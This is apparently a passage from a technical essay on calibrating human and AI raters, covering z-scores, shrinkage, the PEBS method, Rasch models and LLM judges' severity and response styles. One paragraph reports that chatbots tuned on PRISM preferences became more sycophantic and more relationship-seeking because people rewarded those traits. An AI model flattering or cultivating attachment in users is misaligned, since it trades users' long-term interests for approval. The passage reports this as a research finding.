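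WMT has sometimes standardized scores within each batch of 100 to 200 translations instead of across all of a rater's scores. A rater's 70 can then become two different z-scores if the translations in one batch are better than those in another. In the most extreme cases Knowles and Lo found, the rank correlation between a rater's raw scores and z-scores fell to 0.76. Standardizing with a single mean and standard deviation per rater would have kept it at 1.

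### Few scores and lopsided scores

Z-scores are also unreliable for raters who have scored very few items. If a rater has given only two scores and they differ, the higher one always becomes 0.71 and the lower one −0.71, so a rater who gave a 4 and a 5 looks the same as one who gave a 1 and a 5.

Someone who gives nearly every answer the top score causes a similar problem. Suppose a rater gives nineteen 5s and one 4. The 5s become 0.22 and the 4 becomes −4.25, so a mild criticism turns into an extreme one. A 1 in place of the 4 would also become −4.25, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. A rater who gives only 5s has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. WMT drops such raters.

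Knowles and Lo found a real case that was almost as extreme. One rater scored all 100 segments between 83 and 87 on the 100-point slider and gave 51 of them exactly 85. This rater's standard deviation was about 0.8, so moving the slider by one point changed the z-score by about 1.3. On some screens, one point is only about six pixels wide.

Standardization also preserves the shape of a rater's distribution. The English-Japanese raters all scored the same segments, but some gave most of their scores near the two ends of the slider, while others' scores roughly followed a bell curve. After standardization, the first group's scores would still cluster at two ends. Knowles and Lo suggest using the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) instead of the mean and standard deviation, because outliers affect them less. But the interquartile range is zero for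 anyone who gives the same score more than three quarters of the time.

Besides differing in offset and stretch, raters also rank items differently. The median rank correlation between pairs of English-Japanese raters was only 0.25, and standardization can't raise it because it leaves the order of each rater's scores unchanged.

### Shrinkage

Standardization relies on a rater's own mean just as much after three scores as after three thousand. Shrinkage takes the amount of data into account by pulling each rater's estimate towards the average of all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of

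$$w = \frac{\text{between-rater variance}}{\text{between-rater variance} + \text{sampling variance}}$$

The between-rater variance measures how much raters' true offsets differ. The sampling variance measures the uncertainty in one rater's estimated offset, and equals the error variance of a single score divided by the number of scores that rater gave.

Suppose the between-rater variance is 100, the error variance is 500, and a rater's scores average 12 points higher than expected for the work. The last three columns show the average squared error in raters' offsets under three policies.

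| Ratings | Sampling variance | Weight | Offset used | Error if ignored | Error if fully corrected | Error with shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 100 | 500 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 9.6 | 100 | 25 | 20 |

With one rating, correcting for the full 12 points produces on average five times as much error as ignoring the rater's offset. With five ratings, the two approaches produce the same average error, and shrinkage halves it. With twenty, a full correction is nearly as accurate as shrinkage.

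An analyst has to estimate the between-rater variance from the data. Random error makes raters look more different than they are, so the usual estimate is the variance of their estimated offsets minus the average sampling variance. If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero and gives every rater the same offset.

Shrinkage still needs some measure of what score the work deserved. Without one, the rater who saw only the strong system would still look lenient, though less so.

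### A dataset that identifies its raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few large sets of chatbot ratings that record who gave each score. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored 68,371 responses. In each conversation, the person wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number to the rater. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each turn.

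Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Participants had no guidelines on what made an answer good. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. They wanted scores anyway, partly because scores can be converted into rankings but not vice versa.

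This freedom makes severity harder to measure. Someone who asks about abortion may get more refusals than someone who asks for recipes, and refusals lowered scores in PRISM.

### A line for each rater

Arnav Raj's *PEBS* (June 2026) deals with this by using a reward model as a common yardstick. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it fits a line for each person:

score = offset + stretch × reward-model score + error

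This is the linear model from the first section, with the reward model's score in place of the unobserved quality. The method then shrinks each rater's offset and stretch towards the averages across all raters. The reward model doesn't change.

Raj trained the reward model on preferences pooled from PRISM. It identified the preferred answer in 64% of pairs from people who were not in its training data, so it is a fairly rough measure of preference. Raj then fitted lines for 1,394 people with at least six ratings each and tested how well the lines predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors extra weight.

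| Method | Error, in points out of 100 | Improvement over one line for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No calibration | 27.13 | −6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | 0% |
| A separate line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the improvement came from using a separate line for each rater, and shrinkage added a little more. Lines with shrinkage did better than lines without it for 77% of raters.

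By a rough calculation, even perfect knowledge of every rater's offset on PRISM would reduce the error only from 25.5 to about 23.1, so an improvement of about two points is close to the most that correcting offsets could achieve. The offsets have an estimated standard deviation of about 11 points, but they add little to the total error because errors combine as squares and the other sources of error are much larger. Those sources include people's inconsistency and everything about their tastes that the reward model misses.

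Adjusting only the offset gave a 7.46% improvement, while adjusting only the stretch gave 0.74%, so severity matters much more than stretch on PRISM. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because a person's average helps predict their next score regardless of the answer's content. The benefit from stretch disappeared without real reward-model scores.

Some of the 8.58% improvement probably comes from similarities between ratings in the same conversation. Raj divided each person's ratings at random, so ratings from one conversation could be in both the training and test data. When Raj kept whole conversations out of the training data and tested on those, the improvement fell to 5.88%. When Raj trained the method on the earliest 80% of the ratings and tested it on the rest, the improvement was 7.55%. The 5.88% figure seems the best guide to how well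 the method would predict a person's ratings in a new conversation.

Demographics couldn't replace this calibration. Raj compared people's offsets and stretches with their age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

### Raters it helps and raters it hurts

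With about three ratings per person, PEBS predicted scores worse than a single line fitted to everyone. From five ratings onwards it did better than the common line, while separate lines without shrinkage needed about twenty to match it. In theory, shrinkage with the right weights should never do worse on average than the common line, so the result at three ratings suggests that the estimated weights, or the assumptions behind them, were wrong for such small samples. Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five ratings.

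Even with all the data, PEBS made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters, or 28.1%. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, since a few unusual scores can make any method look bad for one person. Others are a predictable result of shrinkage. If a rater is 25 points harsher than average but has given only five scores, the model will greatly underestimate how harsh they are. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups give fewer ratings, shrinkage will pull their estimates towards the average more strongly than others', and recommends checking the results for minority raters separately.

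### Other data and other reward models

PEBS reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, the harm ratings in which Ghafouri and colleagues found many contradictions. This is useful confirmation because all 100 people in PluriHarms rated the same 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings, so differences in their averages can't come from their choice of prompts. But predictions improved only when Raj adjusted both the offset and the stretch, and adjusting either one alone made them worse. The finding that severity matters much more than stretch may therefore be specific to PRISM.

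The results were weaker on OASST2, a collection of chatbot conversations written and rated by volunteers. The improvement was 1.21% and was not significant in one of two statistical tests.

A developer can use a small pilot to forecast how much calibration will help. In the shrinkage example, estimating a rater's offset from five ratings reduced the average squared error by 50, the between-rater variance of 100 times the weight of 0.5. Raj extended this calculation to include stretch and predicted the improvement to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets. On MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale, the forecast was 17.96% but the actual improvement was 0.47%. The method assumes continuous scores with bell-shaped variation, which five ordered categories don't fit well. Models designed for ordered categories may suit such data better.

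PEBS also made predictions much worse for two of the language models that Raj trained as reward models. On coherence scores from HelpSteer2, calibration increased the error by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B, but reduced it by 42% for Phi-3-medium. These results are weak evidence about human raters, because HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators. Raj treated each of the dataset's five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, as a rater.

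Calibration may still fail when a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer. Both failing models did this for coherence, which makes it hard to estimate how other scores change with theirs, though Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failures. When the same language models learned to predict verbosity instead, calibration improved the coherence predictions by about 43%. On the real human ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS worked with all three reward models tested, including one based on a different Llama model.

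### Why calibration doesn't change the order

Calibrating a reward model can't change which of two answers it predicts a person will prefer, or which answer in a longer list it scores highest. As with raters' own scores, the offset cancels when two scores are compared, and a positive stretch preserves their order.

The condition could fail for a rater whose scores tend to fall when the reward model's scores rise. Their estimated stretch is negative, and shrinkage may not pull it above zero. This happened with one of the 1,394 raters on PRISM. Accuracy at predicting preferences was 68.34% with and without per-rater calibration, as the proof implies. PEBS therefore doesn't help a developer who only needs to pick the better answer.

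Calibration can change the size of the gap between two answers. On PRISM, it reduced the Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. That is puzzling, because offsets cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula too, so the gain should come from stretch.

Raj also reports that calibrated scores help in training. In one experiment, a language model trained to earn high rewards did well at first, but with the uncorrected scores its performance collapsed once it had moved a certain distance from its starting point. With calibrated scores it didn't collapse at that distance. However, calibration may have helped just by making the rewards smaller, which has the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Comparing calibration with a uniform reduction in rewards would show whether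 the individual lines mattered.

In another experiment, Raj used calibrated rewards to relabel which answer was better in each PRISM pair, then trained new models on those labels. Accuracy at predicting the preferences of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. The Llama result comes from one training run and the Mistral result from seven.

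These gains are large, but calibration may not have caused them. If both answers in a pair are calibrated for the same rater, a linear adjustment with a positive slope can't reverse the order of their scores, so the uncalibrated reward model would have produced the same labels. The improvement may have come from replacing people's inconsistent choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. Training on labels from the uncalibrated reward model would test this.

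### Stretch, taste and personal models

Raj concludes that differences in stretch on PRISM mostly reflect differences in values. The estimated differences between people were large compared with the noise in their ratings, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6. A stable response style could also produce a high ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the differences come from values.

The way PEBS measures stretch supports Raj's conclusion, though. The reward model was trained on everyone's preferences, so it roughly represents average taste. A rater might use the whole slider but love the blunt answers that most people dislike and hate the warm ones that most people love. Their scores would barely follow the reward model's, or would move in the opposite direction, so PEBS would give them a small or negative stretch. In the first section's terms, their stretch is large and their view of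 quality is different. PEBS can use its estimate to predict their scores whether scale use or taste explains it. An analyst who instead divided their scores by this estimate, to put everyone on a common scale, would be treating a difference in taste as a difference in scale use.

Methods that learn more about a person's taste can predict ratings better than a linear adjustment of scores. P-GenRM, another method from 2026, groups people with similar preferences to predict their ratings. In Raj's comparison on conversations left out of the fitting, it reduced the error by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. But it needs extra computation every time it scores an answer, while PEBS needs only a multiplication and an addition.

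Better predictions of a person's ratings don't necessarily lead to a chatbot they like more. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 took part. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which:

| Version | What it learned from PRISM |
| --- | --- |
| Generic | Nothing |
| Prompted | A description of the person, added to its instructions |
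| Pooled | Everyone's preferences |
| Personal | Everyone's preferences, plus a set of numbers learned for each person |

People preferred both the pooled and the personal version to the other two, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one. This fits the PEBS results reasonably well. The personal version learned from pairs of answers, where a person's severity cancels out, so it couldn't benefit from the offset correction that produced most of the improvement in PEBS. It had to learn individual taste, which is harder to estimate from the roughly 46 ratings the average PRISM participant gave. Tastes may also have changed in two years, which would hide some of the benefit of personal training.

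The pooled and personal versions were also more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user than the generic one. Kirk and colleagues found that people rewarded these traits in short conversations, but warn that the traits could do harm over time. Removing differences in severity wouldn't prevent this, because lenient and severe raters can like flattery equally.

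## What does a Rasch model of raters add?

Calibrating a rater's scores requires an estimate of each answer's quality, which PEBS took from a reward model. The many-facet Rasch model instead estimates the quality of every answer and the severity of every rater together, from the ratings themselves. It also treats scores as ordered categories, the kind of data on which PEBS did poorly. Georg Rasch published the original model for test results in 1960, and John Linacre extended it in the late 1980s to work that people have to mark, such as essays.

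### One formula for answer, criterion and rater

The model describes how a rater chooses between two neighbouring scores:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of score k over the next lower score. On the right, θ is the latent quality of the answer. The difficulty of the criterion, δ, is higher if answers rarely score well on it. The rater's severity is α. The threshold between scores k−1 and k, $\tau_k$, is the answer quality at which the two scores are equally likely when δ and α are both zero. All four terms have the same unit, the logit. If the only scores are pass and fail, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the answer is compared with a bar (δ + α + τ) instead of another answer.

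Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds of a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a harsh one has a severity of 1. For the lenient rater, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1 − 0 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a 5 is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as likely as a 4. For the harsh rater, the log-odds are 1 − 0 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, so a 5 is 0.22 times as likely as a 4.

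We can turn these ratios into probabilities by giving a score of 1 a weight of 1, then multiplying by each ratio in turn to get the weights for scores 2 through 5. The lenient rater's weights are 1, 33, 403, 1,808 and 2,981, and dividing the last by the total gives a 57% chance of a 5.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 0% | 1% | 8% | 35% | 57% | 4.5 |
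| Harsh | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 3.0 |

These two raters differ by 1.5 points on this answer. On an answer with a quality of 4, they would average 4.97 and 4.79, only 0.18 points apart, because neither can go above 5. Subtracting a constant from the lenient rater's scores would therefore overcorrect the best answers. The Rasch model avoids this because severity shifts the odds rather than the score.

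### Raters who favour the middle or the ends

If all raters have the same thresholds, they can differ in severity but not in stretch. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a version in which each rater j has their own thresholds, $\tau_{jk}$. Subtracting the formula for score k+1 from the formula for score k gives the meaning of their spacing:

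$$\log\frac{P_k^2}{P_{k-1}\,P_{k+1}} = \tau_{j,k+1} - \tau_{jk}$$

Quality, difficulty and severity cancel. The right side is the gap between the thresholds on either side of score k, and a wider gap makes k more likely relative to its two neighbours. Raters with widely spaced thresholds therefore favour the middle of the scale, while those with closely spaced thresholds use the ends more.

The table applies this to four imaginary raters and an answer for which quality minus difficulty minus severity is zero.

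| Rater's thresholds | Standard deviation | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 1 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 2.24 | 56% | 2% |
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.12 | 40% | 11% |
| −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.22 | 24% | 32% |
| 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.12 | 5% | 77% |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain the spacing backwards. They write that raters who avoid the high and low scores have closely spaced inner thresholds, while raters who use the full scale have widely spaced ones. But the index they calculate is the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, and they read a large value as a preference for the middle. This interpretation agrees with the formula for the first three raters in the table.

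The index fails for the fourth rater, whose thresholds are in reverse order. The thresholds in the first section couldn't cross because they divided a single line into segments. A Rasch threshold only compares two neighbouring scores, so the thresholds can come out in any order. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the score between them is never the most likely one. The fourth rater gives a 1 or a 5 seven times as often as the second, yet their thresholds have the same standard deviation. Subtracting the threshold between 1 and 2 from the one between 4 and 5 would distinguish the two raters, giving 3 for the second and −3 for the fourth.

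### Why raters need shared answers

The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters are linked, meaning that a chain of shared answers connects every rater to every other. In both designs below, four raters score two answers each.

| Answer | Unconnected design | Connected design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Eva, Finn | Eva, Finn |
| Second | Eva, Finn | Finn, Gita |
| Third | Gita, Hugo | Gita, Hugo |
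| Fourth | Gita, Hugo | Hugo, Eva |

In the unconnected design, if we add 1 to the severity of Gita and Hugo and 1 to the quality of the two answers they scored, θ − α stays the same, and so does every probability. Collecting more scores from the same pairs therefore wouldn't help us distinguish the new values from the old ones.

In the connected design, raising Gita's severity by 1 would require raising the quality of the second and third answers by 1 to keep her expected scores the same. That would raise Finn's and Hugo's expected scores unless their severities also rose by 1, and Eva's severity would then have to rise in the same way. All severities and qualities would rise by 1, so no comparison would change. The connected design assigns answers to raters differently but needs no extra ratings.

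As with anchors, a single shared answer is not enough, because random error can hide the difference in severity between two raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with overlap between groups of raters as well as within them.

Random assignment can partly replace linkage. If each pair received randomly chosen answers, an analyst could assume that the two sets were equally good on average. That assumption would be poor with two answers per pair but reasonable with several hundred.

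### A new ranking of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI released from its 2020 research on training summarisation models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 systems, counting human-written reference summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

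At least two people scored each of 371 summaries. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Kappa was low partly because most raters gave many 7s. Pairs of raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

Three of the raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, had very widely spaced thresholds for many systems and so appeared to favour the middle of the scale.

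In the raw averages, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, scored highest of the trained models. A smaller model trained on summaries of news articles came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment for raters, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of T5 and the human-written references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems, because some systems had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or favoured the middle of the scale.

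The evidence for that conclusion is weak, mainly because they fitted the model to each system separately. Each fit needs its own zero point, and they don't describe any step that links the 19 scales. They can't have set the average quality in each fit to zero, since every system would then tie. If they set the average severity to zero, the comparison has a serious flaw, because the model can't correct for differences in average severity between the systems' raters. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but A's raters have severities of −1, 0 and 1 while B's have severities of 0, 1 and 2. In separate fits, B's raters would also come out at −1, 0 and 1, and B's quality would come out one logit too low.

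The way OpenAI assigned the work reduces this danger but makes the new ranking harder to explain. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so most of the difference in severity should already have cancelled out of the raw averages. Some of the change in ranking also appeared when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler model with no rater terms, which moved one of the human-feedback models up to second place, just behind T5.

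Separate fits also discard most of the links between raters. Within one system's data, raters can be linked only through summaries that two people scored. There are 371 such summaries, or about 20 per system, and connecting 15 raters takes at least 14, since each one links only two. Each combination of rater and system had about 22 ratings on average, which is not much for estimating a severity and six thresholds, especially when raters hardly used the low scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that many of their estimates of middle-favouring may be noisy, and call the whole analysis a proof of concept.

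They tried a joint model with a term for each system, but the data couldn't determine its values, probably because the model already had a quality value for every summary. Adding 1 to a system's term and subtracting 1 from the quality of each of its summaries leaves the predicted ratings the same. Leaving out the system term should solve this. An analyst could fit all the summaries together, with one severity per rater, and then average the quality estimates for each system. Until somebody does that, the reordering is a reason to check the raw ranking but not to replace it.

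### Thousands of raters on one scale

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a better test because its creators planned the ratings around the model. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) defined a range from supportive speech to calls for genocide, then wrote ten questions to cover it, most with five possible answers. They recruited 11,143 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer the questions about some 50,000 social media comments.

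Each rater received 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that all raters shared, and each of the other 20 also went to three other raters. The researchers selected every batch to include both mild and hateful comments, so that nobody would see only one part of the range. They then checked that all the raters and comments formed a single network, in which any two points were at most six steps apart.

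The estimated difficulties of the questions mostly followed the intended order, from −2.62 for negative sentiment, through 0.61 for dehumanising language, to 3.11 for calls for genocide. A comment therefore has to be far more hateful for raters to say that it calls for genocide than for them to call it negative.

A severe rater in this corpus is one who gives low hatefulness scores. The estimated severities had a reliability of 0.94, so about 94% of the variation in them came from real differences between raters and the rest from estimation error. Shrinkage would therefore typically give each rater's own estimate a weight of about 0.94. That weight is probably somewhat too high, because the model treats a rater's ten answers about one comment as independent evidence, but someone who misreads a joke as an insult will probably get several of the ten wrong.

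Agreement on the individual questions was low. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on all ten. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to, since a severe and a lenient rater should give different answers about the same comment. The model instead requires each rater to be consistent.

But a rater's severity varies with the subject. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, holding the question difficulties fixed, and compared the two severities of 4,276 raters who had scored both kinds. For the typical Black rater, the odds of giving a higher hatefulness score were 1.42 times as high when the comment targeted Black people as when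 it targeted white people. For the typical white rater, they were 0.97 times as high. Raters' political views also made a difference.

Variation within both groups was wide, and most of the adjustments the researchers estimated for individuals were not significantly different from zero. With 26 comments per person, these estimates are weak evidence about whether individuals shift. The group difference still shows that a single severity value per rater can be wrong in a predictable way. The same could happen with chatbot answers if a rater is strict about medical advice and lenient about poems, because a single value would undercorrect the medical scores and overcorrect the poem scores.

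Kennedy and colleagues also tested two ways of using the severities to train a language model, and both could work for reward models. The first trains the model to predict the adjusted hatefulness score directly. The second trains it to predict each rater's answers, with the rater's severity as an extra input, and then converts the predictions into a score. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.84 with either method. The first method had a slightly smaller typical error, while the second also predicts the answer to each question, which helps to explain a score.

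### When the ratings don't fit

The Rasch model also assumes that every rater and every criterion distinguishes good answers from bad ones equally sharply. Other item-response models let this vary. Kennedy and colleagues rejected them because which of two questions is harder can then depend on the comment being judged. In a Rasch model, two answers with the same total score from the same raters on the same questions always get the same estimate. Under the more flexible models, the estimates can differ. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) raises this as an objection to using those models in AI benchmarks, since two AI models with equal accuracy can receive different estimates of ability.

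When only the total matters, a careless rater's score counts as much as a careful one's, so analysts have to find the careless raters separately, using fit statistics. Kennedy and colleagues used one called infit, which compares how far a rater's answers lie from the model's predictions with how far they should lie by chance. The model predicts a value of 1. Higher values mean more erratic answers, and lower values mean answers that are too predictable, perhaps because the rater keeps choosing the same options.

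Kennedy and colleagues removed raters with an infit below 0.37 or above 1.9, along with those who failed other checks, such as whether they noticed which group a comment was about. They kept 7,619 of the 11,143 raters. They also merged answer options that raters didn't use consistently, which left the questions on violence and genocide with two options instead of five. After these changes, the questions fitted the model well, partly because the researchers had removed what didn't fit.

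Removing raters for poor fit can also remove a response style. Suppose most raters have the evenly spaced thresholds in the second row of the earlier table, and quality minus difficulty minus severity is again zero for each answer. The rater who favours the middle would then have an infit of 0.54 and be kept. The rater with reversed thresholds would have an infit of 3.5 and be removed, even if this person chose the endpoints out of conviction.

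Estimation can fail even when the statistical model is right. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results in 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used tests of language models, and compared four methods of fitting item-response models. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size gave unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

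These simulations had no human raters, so they don't directly test the many-facet model. But the conditions that caused trouble resemble OpenAI's summarisation data, which has 19 systems, 15 raters and a great many top scores. They matter less for the hate speech corpus, which has thousands of raters. A developer can test a planned study the same way, by inventing system qualities and rater severities, simulating the ratings, and checking whether the model recovers the invented values.

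*Rating the Raters* argues that misfit is information about the questions, the raters or the concept being measured, and supporters of Rasch models don't treat it as a reason to choose a more flexible model. The corpus gives this view some support. The researchers learned from the poor fit of the five-option questions on violence and genocide that people couldn't tell neighbouring options apart, which an average would have hidden. But a high infit could come from a careless rater, an extreme responder, or someone who knows more about a subject than the others do, and a developer would have to read that person's ratings to find out which. Good fit also doesn't rule out a bias that all the raters share. If every rater prefers long answers, the model will still fit well and will give long answers higher quality estimates.

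## Do language models have response styles when they act as judges?

Language models now do much of the rating people used to do. Developers usually decide whether to trust a model as a judge by comparing its scores with human scores, but this comparison can mislead them if the model and the people use the scale differently.

Suppose people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. One judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 2, 4 and 5. A developer who counts exact matches would choose the second judge, which matches two of the human scores while the first matches none. Yet adding a point to each of the first judge's scores would make them all match, while no adjustment that preserves order can fix the second judge's scores, because it ranks the two weakest answers in the wrong order. The first judge's scores correlate more strongly with the human scores (1.0 against 0.8), but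 the correlation wouldn't show how severe that judge is.

### Twelve judges and 977 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested hypotheses fixed before data collection by having 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point spread, all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

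The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so the raters' leniency is uncertain. This affects estimates of how far each model's scores are from a fair human standard, but not comparisons between the models.

A second test used four sets of English essays, each with scores from two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of the most lenient and most severe of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven raters will usually span a wider range than two, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times that of the human raters. Untrained people might have differed more than these raters did.

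As with human raters, averaging repeated scores made a model's results more stable but did not remove its severity.

The models also seemed to have a smaller stretch than people. On the Brazilian essays, their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because an essay in the top fifth by human score probably got there partly through a generous rating, and a second rating will tend to be lower whoever gives it. The English essays allow a fairer test, which sorts the essays by one rater's scores and compares the models with the other rater. In that test, the models had a smaller stretch than people on two of the four sets, about the same on the third and a larger one on the fourth.

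Judges that score several criteria at once can also show a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences all the separate scores. The study measured it as the correlation that remained between the criteria after accounting for the essay's overall quality. The planned comparison suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained raters, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When the models scored the same English criteria as the raters, the result reversed. The median model's remaining correlation was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The author added this second comparison after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

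### Nine models on the hate speech scale

On the hate speech scale, severity means reluctance to call a comment hateful, so most people would call a model with low severity strict.

*Rating the Raters* placed nine models on this scale using 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, ranging from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater whose severity is zero, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 3.6 times as high, and GPT-5.4's were 1.2 times as high. In a group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (a correlation of 0.52), so the difference from people may be smaller for newer models.

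The models found more fault than people did in both hate speech detection and essay scoring, where 11 of the 12 judges scored below the human average. But a model's strictness doesn't seem to be fixed. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient essay judge but the most likely of the nine models to flag hate speech, so a developer can't assume that a model strict on one task will be strict on another.

A model's severity also varied between questions about the same comment. Relative to their overall severity, the models were more likely to label a comment "hate speech" but less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 88% of both people and models agreed that a comment about violent acts against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people and 11% of models said that it called for genocide. Subtracting a single severity value from a model's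 ratings would leave errors in opposite directions on the "hate speech" question and the more specific ones.

A scale built only from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, so some answer options on those questions were never the most likely choice.

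Agreement statistics gave little sign of this problem. Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.76 for violence and 0.72 for dehumanisation, though only 0.55 for genocide. Raters can agree well on a badly functioning scale if, for example, they all jump from "strongly disagree" to "agree" at about the same point. The questions may have contributed to the problem, since people had also used these options inconsistently.

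### Avoiding the endpoints

The clearest evidence that models avoid endpoints comes from studies in which they answered surveys while role-playing as people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, including their age, education and job, and asked them to answer 68 survey statements as those employees would. On average, the models chose endpoints 22 percentage points less often than the employees did, and midpoints 17 points more often.

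Two months later, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, repeated the test with newer models and found much the same pattern:

| Respondents | Endpoint answers | Midpoint answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 263 employees | 27% | 21% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.4% | 33% |
| Median of 47 text-generating models | 3% | 38% |

The employees' answers reflect their own response styles, so 27% isn't necessarily the right share of endpoint answers. The difference still matters to anyone who uses human answers as the standard for a model.

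Uncertainty could explain some of it. A profile is a very weak guide to how a person will answer, and a guess near the middle of the scale is rarely far wrong. The later audit also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. Suppose such a model gives the scores from 1 to 5 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 30%. The average is 3.75, so a researcher who rounds it will record a 4 for everyone with these probabilities, although the model gave a 5 a 30% chance.

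When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, the spread of answers came much closer to the human one. On a measure where 1 means identical distributions, the decision models scored 0.83 to 0.96 with random draws and 0.59 to 0.78 with rounding. But the draws weakened the relationships between a respondent's answers, because each draw was independent of the others. Asking a text-generating model the same question 20 times didn't recover the human spread, since its answers hardly varied.

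An automatic judge reads the answer it is scoring, so it has less to guess than a model asked to answer as a stranger would. It may therefore avoid the ends of the scale less, and the essay results suggest that this depends on the task.

### Do models tend to agree?

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests whether models show acquiescence as people do. Five models classified legal texts, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes-or-no questions about the first label. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

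The counts support a slightly different conclusion. The table compares GPT-4o's answers about 3,394 English items with what its original choices between labels imply.

| Question | "No" answers if consistent | Actual "no" answers |
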